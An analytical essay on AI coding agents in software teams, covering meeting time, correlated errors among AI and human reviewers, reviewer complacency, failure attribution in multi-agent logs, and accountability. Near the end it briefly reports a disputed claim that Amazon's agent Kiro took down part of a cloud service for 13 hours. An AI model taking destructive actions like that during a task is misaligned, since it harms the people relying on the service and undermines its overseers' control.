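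Growth is at least as good an explanation for the rise in meeting time. Anthropic tripled in size over the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Tripling gives each employee three times as many potential colleagues to talk to and raises the number of communication channels about ninefold, which could easily cause a 16 to 20 percent rise in meeting time. The company also hired more people in non-technical roles, who may have more meetings. The 16 percent figure avoids that problem because it covers only technical staff who manage no one, but it doesn't account for growth or seniority. The share of junior technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent over a similar period.

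Data from other firms also show no general fall in meetings, although most of the data concern AI assistants rather than agents. A Microsoft review of research on AI and calendars finds that faster individual work often leads to more meetings, more overlap between them, and more catching up from automatic summaries. Thirty-seven percent of sustained AI users say they attend fewer meetings. Microsoft concludes that AI alone does not reduce meetings, and that a team's habits determine whether the time saved goes into better collaboration or a fuller calendar.

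ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, compared 10,584 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent and on chat and messaging by 145 percent. AI probably did not cause all of this increase, because 57 percent of the AI users in ActivTrak's data spend less than 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. A new job or a busier season could also increase email and messaging. In its 2026 report, ActivTrak found that collaboration had risen by 34 percent and multitasking by 12 percent. These figures are consistent with people coordinating more, but they don't show whether people were coordinating with colleagues or with AI, or whether AI contributed to the increase.

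The best-supported conclusion is that meetings have not become rarer, and may have become somewhat more common. Their purpose may plausibly have changed, since people who no longer write the code themselves still have to agree on what it should do. Calendars can't show this because they record only who met and for how long. Testing it would require comparing what teams discussed before and after they adopted agents, in companies whose size stayed about the same.

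## Whether mistakes are caught

People also catch mistakes during the reviews, questions and meetings that take up a team's time. When five people build an invoicing system, the one writing the payment page may notice that the tax figure it receives is wrong, even though checking it was nobody's job. Another, who once worked in accounting, may spot a rounding error that the others missed. Replacing some of these people with agents may save coordination time, but it also removes these unplanned checks.

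### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A larger team catches more mistakes only if its members miss different ones. If a tester and a reviewer each miss 40 percent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, the reviewer misses 40 percent of what the tester let through, so 16 percent of faults reach customers. But if the reviewer reads the tester's report first and adopts its verdict half the time, their misses overlap more. Among the faults the tester missed, the reviewer misses all of those where it adopts the verdict and 40 percent of the rest, or 70 percent overall. As a result, 28 percent of faults reach customers, although the reviewer's own miss rate is still 40 percent.

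Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of faults that both checkers miss as

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. Copying half of the verdicts gives r = 0.5, and 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 is 0.28. At r = 1 the reviewer misses everything the tester misses and adds nothing.

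The pair can also miss 28 percent of faults without any copying. For example, a quarter of the faults might depend on a fact that neither person knows, such as the terms of a customer's contract, and each person might independently miss a fifth of the rest. Each then misses 40 percent of all faults, and the pair misses 28 percent. Copying and shared ignorance give different results only when the team adds more checkers of the same kind.

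| Checkers | Unrelated misses | Later checkers copy the first verdict half the time | A quarter of faults invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 19.6% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 25.0% |

If two checkers miss the same fault because neither knows a particular fact, adding a third checker helps very little unless that checker knows it. A team that measures only how often two checkers miss the same fault can't tell whether a missing fact is the cause.

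### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how models answer multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picking. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, another good model is more likely to make the same ones.

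In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Multiple-choice questions somewhat exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because a well-written wrong option tempts people too. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

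Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and with r at 0.39, adding more models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were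 ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be readings that a minority of people would defend.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

One remedy is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 openly available models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

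The formula shows why this helps so little. If both checkers miss 20 percent of faults, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping r at 0.36 and replacing one checker with another that misses 10 percent lowers it to 6.3 percent. A team choosing an AI reviewer should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Running the same agent again is a weak check on its work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding tasks on which an agent submitted a patch in all five attempts and every patch was wrong. The patches closely resembled one another, which suggests that the agent misread the task the same way each time.

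*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4 percent drew a comment from only one reviewer. Osmani concludes that a team should run two reviewers with different strengths. But low overlap alone doesn't show that the reviewers find different faults, since four tools that commented at random would also rarely overlap. Nobody knew in advance where the faults were, so the engineer also couldn't count the ones that all four missed.

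### Failures that give no sign

Loud failures, in which a script does not run or does not return every result, are easier to catch than silent ones, in which a result is wrong but shows no sign of it. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) separated the two kinds of failure when it tested six models on 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python. As a chatbot, a model only wrote the script. As an agent, it could also run and revise the script and decide when to stop.

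The chatbots succeeded on 84 percent of tasks and the agents on 97 percent. The agents removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. Letting the chatbot revise its script after writing it achieved most of the gain, which fits the explanation that an error message signals that something needs fixing, while a plausible wrong number does not.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate. If the agents removed every loud failure and exactly half of the silent ones, about 10 of the chatbots' 16 failures per 100 tasks were loud and 6 were silent, and the agents' 3 remaining failures were all silent.

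| Per 100 tasks (estimated) | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84 | 97 |
| Loud failures | 10 | about 0 |
| Silent failures | 6 | 3 |
| Share of complete-looking results that are wrong | 1 in 15 | 1 in 33 |

An agent's finished script is more trustworthy than a chatbot's, but nearly every mistake that now reaches a colleague is the kind colleagues find hardest to see. Galiani et al. conclude that researchers still need to check code that seems to work.

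A silent failure also does more damage the longer it lasts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that completed most individual requests completed only about half of the chains. Once verified, the agents' earlier code was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The agents failed because they built on mistakes they had not noticed. Teams of agents spread errors in much the same way, and in both cases checking between steps helps more than checking at the end.

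### Do agents make people careless?

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a usually reliable machine's work less carefully. If checking a script takes ten minutes, even a checker who misses nothing finds a wrong one about every two and a half hours among a chatbot's complete-looking scripts, and every five and a half hours among the agent's. Most people's attention drifts when they go that long without finding an error.

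Checking less is sometimes reasonable, however. A person who catches half of the chatbot's silent failures lets 3 wrong results through per 100 tasks, and so does a person who never checks the agent's scripts. But if a research group also uses agents to run three times as many analyses and checks none of them, 9 wrong results get through where 3 did before.

Awan designed the study of open-source developers to test for complacency. Reviews became faster and more permissive after agents arrived, as expected if reviewers were complacent, but they changed in the same way in repositories without agents. Awan also found longer pull request descriptions, slightly better testing on all three measures, and no drop in coding effort.

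Awan found that reviews also became looser in repositories without agents, so the trend is not evidence that agents weaken review, though it would have seemed so without a comparison group. The testing figures weakly suggest the opposite. AI in general could still be responsible, because developers in repositories without agents may use AI tools privately. Faster reviews are also not necessarily worse, since none of Awan's measures counts the faults that reviewers missed.

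*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis of the same public dataset, supports a narrower version of the claim. It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, and compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

| Reviews of agents' pull requests | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
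| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code in the latest tenth of their reviews than in the earliest tenth. In the same repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 to 29.1 percent over the first half of 2025, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

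The two analyses can both be right. Awan compared repositories with and without agents, while Yu and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. If reviewers became more lenient towards agents and stricter towards people, these changes could partly cancel out in a repository's average.

Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval under a growing workload fits their data best. They argue that reviewers with rational grounds for more trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely, and they take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers inspected less closely. That inference is weak, because better code also attracts fewer comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. But approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date,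 which suggests that improvement in the agents doesn't explain the whole increase.

It is therefore unproven that agents make people careless in general, but plausible that they do so for people who review many agents' changes. Settling the question would require planting the same faults in pull requests that reviewers see early and late in their experience with agents, and counting how many they find at each stage.

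### People who check with AI's help

Two randomised experiments used code with faults that were planted or known in advance, although people had written the code in both. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. For some reviews, they started from a review written by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. They kept 89 percent of the issues it had raised and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. Developers found more low-severity problems with ChatGPT's review than without it, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

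In another condition, the supposed AI review listed every planted problem correctly. The developers still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and confirm it in the code. Even a perfect AI reviewer would have shortened these reviews only if the developers had accepted its findings without checking them.

In a larger experiment outside software development, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams had seven hours to reproduce results from published social science papers and look for errors in the code behind them. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some could work only through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

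| Average per team | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams that used ChatGPT freely found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The difference in minor errors could have been due to chance. Using ChatGPT did not lead teams to report more false errors, so the harm was in the real errors they missed. The experiment took place in 2024, and the models have improved a lot since. But weak models alone may not explain the result, because the team members could read everything themselves.

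Both experiments fit the example of the reviewer who reads the tester's report first. People who see an AI's findings before looking for themselves focus on the same places, so the mistakes they miss overlap with those the AI misses. A team can avoid this with little effort by having the person write down their own concerns before opening the AI's review.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February, named the bug among its five most important comments 47.7 percent of the time. In July, Claude Opus 5 did so 71.9 percent of the time, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

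The collection was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in comments before the merge and missed the other half, which surfaced later. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, so the reviewers and Opus 5 together caught 82.1 percent of all the bugs.

If the misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 86 percent. Applying Gorbett and colleagues' formula to these figures gives a correlation of about 0.17 between people's misses and the model's, well below the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but a person and an AI seem to make a better pair of checkers than two AIs. Yang and colleagues also found that people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain and relatively worse at spotting severe bugs and reliability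 problems. The 82.1 percent figure assumes that each reviewed separately, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines. On 800 pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 23 percent of the bugs in those pull requests were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. The agents also rarely ran the code, and some were misled by descriptions of the change. The longer descriptions that Awan found could therefore help or mislead an AI reviewer.

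Some rules cannot be worked out from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke only industry conventions, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. The share that AI reviewers caught ranged from none to all, depending on how much the code revealed about the rule. A panel of four models from three families showed the same pattern. Each experiment used only five small functions, but the results illustrate the table's last column, in which extra checkers add little because they all lack the necessary fact.

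AI can catch mistakes that human reviewers miss, often because people lack time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. In one review, the AI found a problem in the raw code that, if real, undermined the paper's main data. A scientist commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

### False alarms

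The detection rate alone is a poor guide, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often a reviewer found a known defect and how many of its comments were useful. The best systems, running on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 defects. That is lower than Opus 5's rate mainly because the models are older and all the defects had escaped the original review. For GPT-5-mini on bugs that had escaped review, Yang and colleagues found a rate of 33.4 percent, close to the 33.7 percent in *CR-Bench-v2*.

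Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1 percent of the defects, yet 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments might well keep it and believe that the code was being properly checked for bugs.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tests how often AI reviewers catch defects in AI-written code and how often they wrongly reject sound changes. The researchers planted 65 defects and prepared 69 sound changes. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects before review. Eight AI models then each reviewed the rest, catching between 31 and 46 of the 47 remaining defects and wrongly rejecting between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes.

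| Reviewer | Known faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People, open-source projects (Yang and colleagues) | 50%, by construction | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5, same projects | 72% | not measured |
| Both together | 82% | not measured |
| Gemini Code Assist (Pereira and colleagues) | 8% | 22% of comments not useful |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, astrophysics code | 98% | 58% of sound changes rejected |

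The effect of a 58 percent false-alarm rate depends on how common faults are. If 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer like GPT-5.6 Sol rejects about 62 changes, of which 10 are faulty. If agents improve and only 3 are faulty, it rejects about 59, of which 3 are faulty. As agents improve, the same reviewer's rejections therefore become less likely to be correct, and a person who has to judge them has more reason to dismiss them.

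In the astrophysics project, a rejected change went back to another agent, so a false alarm mostly used computing time. That let the researchers choose the strictest reviewer. Where a person has to settle each rejection, choosing the strictest reviewer would lengthen reviews, which have already grown longer in firms that adopted agents.

### Which checks gain and which lose

Checking only whether work runs loses most of its value when an agent did the work. A program that started and passed its tests used to be decent evidence that its author had taken care. An agent revises its work until the errors stop, so right and wrong results now both normally pass. Tests that the agent wrote itself are particularly weak evidence, because an agent that misread a rounding rule will probably write a test that expects the wrong rounding.

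Checks against something outside the work become more useful when an agent does the work. Someone who knows the business can write the expected result for a few invoices before the agent starts, or compare a month's total with the bank statement. A researcher can run an agent's statistical script on invented data whose true answer is known. These checks don't require reading the code, and they catch errors that show no visible sign. But somebody has to know the right answer or how to get it, which takes the same project knowledge as writing a good briefing.

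AI review is useful as a first pass because it now finds most known bugs in open-source code and can read every change. Adding a second or third AI reviewer helps much less. Yang and colleagues improved detection by 4.7 percent by having several agents work together, at more than five times the cost. They improved it by 5.8 percent, at a tenth more cost, by telling a single agent to explore more widely.

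Reading every line is a poor use of reviewers' time, since each fault takes longer and longer to find. Their time is better spent on large changes, on unwritten rules, and on whether the team will be able to maintain the result. A team that samples the remaining changes can plant known faults in them, as the astrophysicists did, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many faults they catch. The measurement is rough at first, since a reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate between about 40 and 80 percent.

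Colleagues sometimes notice mistakes while doing other work, and when agents replace them, this check is the most likely to disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. If one person with four agents replaces a team of five, the agent building the payment page may pass along a wrong tax figure that fits the expected format. Only one person is left who might notice the error, and that person will probably also be accountable for it.

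## Who answers for the work

Suppose a payment page charges customers in one country the wrong tax. One agent took the rate from an outdated internal wiki page, and another built the page that shows the total. A developer wrote the briefs for both agents, and a colleague approved their changes. Asking who is responsible can then mean asking who made the mistake, who could have prevented it, or who has to explain it and bear the consequences.

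The agent that read the wiki made the mistake. Several others could have prevented it, including whoever looked after the wiki page, the developer, the approver, and the other agent if its brief had asked for a check. The developer or the approver will have to explain it, since nobody can sue, dismiss or embarrass an agent. When one person does all the work, the same person makes the mistake, could have prevented it, and has to explain it. Each extra person or agent is another who might have made the mistake or could have prevented it, and whoever has to explain it may not have made it or been able to prevent it.

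Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain the work and bear the consequences of its faults. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a similar definition by Mark Bovens, in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An agent can help with the justification by keeping logs and recording its reasons, as *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) recommends, but people still bear the consequences.

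### Finding who made the mistake

The name on a change doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding tools and found that they assign credit in opposite ways. GitHub Copilot's agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's account, with a label in the text, and users can switch off the line that credits the agent in a commit. If a team uses both tools, a person's name in its history may mean that they wrote the change or that they asked for it.

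Tracing a fault inside a group of agents is harder still. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of 184 failed attempts by multi-agent systems to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculation. Three experts searched the logs for the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors.

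Two later studies did better. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the model everything each agent had read as well as everything it had written. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) went back to the original logs. Its method works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, traces those links back from the wrong answer, and picks up to four steps that may have caused it. It then uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

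| Study | Failed runs | What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | What the agents wrote | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | What they wrote and read | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | The same 184 | What the agents wrote | 69% | 45% |

The bottom row combines the results for the two parts of the collection. The rows also differ in whether the model had the correct answer to the task. The model in Chen and colleagues' study had the answer; without it, the figures fell to 59.1 and 26.1 percent. Liao and colleagues' model never had the answer, and Zhang and colleagues averaged over both conditions.

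Fuller logs would help anyone setting up a mixed team. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the system's settings, step-level accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent. They also estimate that in at least 21 percent of the original 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Keeping complete logs takes few resources, and a team can't recreate missing logs after an outage.

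A tool that names the right agent about two times in three is good enough for debugging, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes, but it is a poor basis for deciding which colleague's brief was at fault. Most of these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A stronger model would probably do better, although three newer open models did worse than GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' method.

A perfect score may not be possible, because experts disagree about the right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to start with a web search, while another accepts starting with code. Models matched the experts much better when the researchers allowed several defensible answers.

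Definitions also cause part of the trouble. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of failed airline tasks in which the benchmark placed an omission at the point where the agent gave up, while GPT-4o looked for the original cause. GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs, and it did worse overall than a rule that always picks the last step. When the researchers explicitly gave another model the definition, its answers moved from about a quarter of the way through the run to about three quarters.

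### Who could have prevented it

Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the fault lies with the agent that invented the fact, because that was the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues put the fault on the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Both definitions are reasonable, but in a mixed team the checker is often a person, so the choice of definition decides whether a logged failure is blamed on the agent or on its reviewer.

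The timing of errors also limits what a supervisor could have done. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but visible signs of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. In at least half of the runs, the agent had at most one step to recover after the error.

A supervisor who directs several agents and steps in when one looks wrong will usually be too late to save that run. They can still discard it and start again, and they lose little work if they notice before the merge. Supervisors control the work mainly through the brief and the review. It seems mostly unfair to me to blame them for not intervening halfway through a run, but not for writing a careless brief or approving work they haven't read.

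### Why people check less when they share the work

When several people could prevent a fault, each has less reason to try. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves a version of this for teams where only the joint output is visible, not each member's contribution.

Suppose member i puts in effort aᵢ at a personal cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and the team's efforts together produce output worth x. Pay can depend only on x, so each member receives a share sᵢ(x), and the shares add up to x. The team as a whole does best when each member keeps working until one more unit of effort adds exactly as much output as it costs that member:

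∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

A member who considers only their own pay stops earlier, at the point where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, meaning that each one keeps all of every extra dollar. But the shares add up to x, so the members must split each extra dollar, and no sharing rule satisfies this condition for a team of two or more.

For example, suppose an hour of careful checking saves a team $100 and takes effort the checker values at $30. If the members share the savings equally, a checker on a team of three receives $33 and does the work. On a team of four, the checker would receive only $25 and so skips it, and the team misses a net gain of $70.

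Holmström's remedy is to stop dividing all of the joint output among the members. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes the simplest form, which pays everyone a fixed wage if the joint result is as good as it should be and nothing otherwise. An outside owner has to keep the unpaid wages, or the members would share them and the incentive would vanish. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this scheme does not generally work when members dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint output.

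Most developers earn a salary, so the theorem applies to them only loosely, through praise, promotion and blame. If one person with four agents replaces a team of five, that person takes all the credit and blame, and so has the full incentive to check the work. If five people each bring four agents, the hidden contribution is mostly the checking, because the repository logs every change but not how closely anyone read it.

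In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found a similar effect where no money was involved. They had students talk over an intercom, then played them a recording of another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who believed four others were. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

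If real groups had behaved like this, with each member deciding separately, the chance that at least one person helped would have been about 86 percent with two listeners and 84 percent with five, so the extra listeners would have added nothing. A code review is not an emergency, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply, but adding a second approver may not double the checking.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

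Philosophers have asked whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. The manufacturer is still responsible for anything the machine does that the manual doesn't describe.

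A machine that learns during use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what they do.

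One reply is that people control the decision to use the machine, even if they don't control everything it does. A developer can't predict which lines an agent will get wrong but knows it will get some wrong, much as a manager does with a new employee. Matthias partly concedes this point, noting in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings.

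Another reply separates blame from liability. The law often makes people pay for harm they did not control, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) treats the question as one of designing policies that allow for the limits of prediction. Insurance can also cover the cost. Neither liability nor insurance settles whether anyone deserves blame.

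The most important reply for software is that a person can read a change before it takes effect, which nobody can do with a lift's decision. Matthias considered this remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer and dismissed it, because if an expert were available to check every machine, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". That is true only if checking takes as long as doing the work. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a change that would have taken four hours to write saves most of that time. The reviewer also knows the facts and can refuse the change, which meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility. The gap remains for any change that nobody had time to read.

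The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The same accident can raise both Matthias's worry that nobody can fairly be blamed and Elish's that people will blame somebody anyway.

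### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame fit Elish's account better than the common expectation that people will blame the machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies for *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), with 296 to 602 participants each. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

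In all four studies, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. In one of the studies, some participants judged another person and others imagined themselves in the role.

| Responsibility, out of 100 | Human teammate | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Judging someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Judging oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People were easier on themselves than on others by about 8 to 10 points, and having an AI teammate raised the responsibility assigned to the human by about the same amount. The best-supported explanation for the AI's effect is that participants saw it as less autonomous. The effect did not depend on whether they felt threatened by the AI or thought it had a mind.

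If that explanation is right, people may blame the human less as agents visibly work on their own for longer periods. The studies can't test this. They used imagined situations, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Someone whose job is at stake may also be much quicker to blame the agent.

### What vendors, projects and employers require

The companies that sell coding agents place responsibility on their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reviews 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The terms generally give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality, however much the agent did by itself. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Such terms support the view Matthias gave The Irish Times (2023),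 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Farrag and Saber compared such terms with what the tools do. The terms for Cursor, Claude Code and individual Copilot users require the customer to check the output, but the researchers found no record in any of the tools showing that someone had done so. GitHub's audit log shows that a person submitted a review, but not what they assessed. Claims that records are missing are easy to get wrong, and independent readers refuted five of the study's eight such claims. But its central claim, that the tools keep no record of the output being checked, is consistent with what the logs contain.

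The sharpest mismatch is at Cursor, whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, while one of its features lets an agent approve pull requests below a risk level that the customer sets. By contrast, GitHub's own agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it either, so where a project requires approval, someone else has to give it.

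Open-source projects can't rely on employment contracts, so some have written their own rules. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every kernel change needs. That line certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a human can certify this, and that person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI tool.

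According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's policy on AI-assisted code grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0. Sasha Levin, who wrote up the policy, did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult, since a change with no "Assisted-by" line looks the same whether or not an agent wrote it. But the person who signs a change is responsible for it even if no one detects that an agent was involved.

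*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) studied four prominent developers, all of whom kept ownership of the outcome. One of them, Simon Willison, objects to junior engineers who hand colleagues huge untested pull requests and expect reviewers to do the rest. Four well-known programmers are limited evidence of ordinary practice, but Willison's complaint points to a real weakness in review. Submitters who count on an approver have less reason to check their own work, and the approver may be counting on them to have checked it.

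Companies have reportedly tightened approval rules after outages, and Amazon is the best-known case. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported on an internal email and briefing obtained by the Financial Times. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also disputes a report, summarised by Tech Brew (2026), that its coding agent Kiro took down part of its cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025.

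Amazon's explanation of the one incident it accepts, as described in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, is that an engineer acted on wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, the agent presented outdated information as current, and whoever maintained the wiki could have prevented the error. A sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied, because a person carried out the change. A rule covering everything AI had influenced would apply to nearly all of a modern developer's work.

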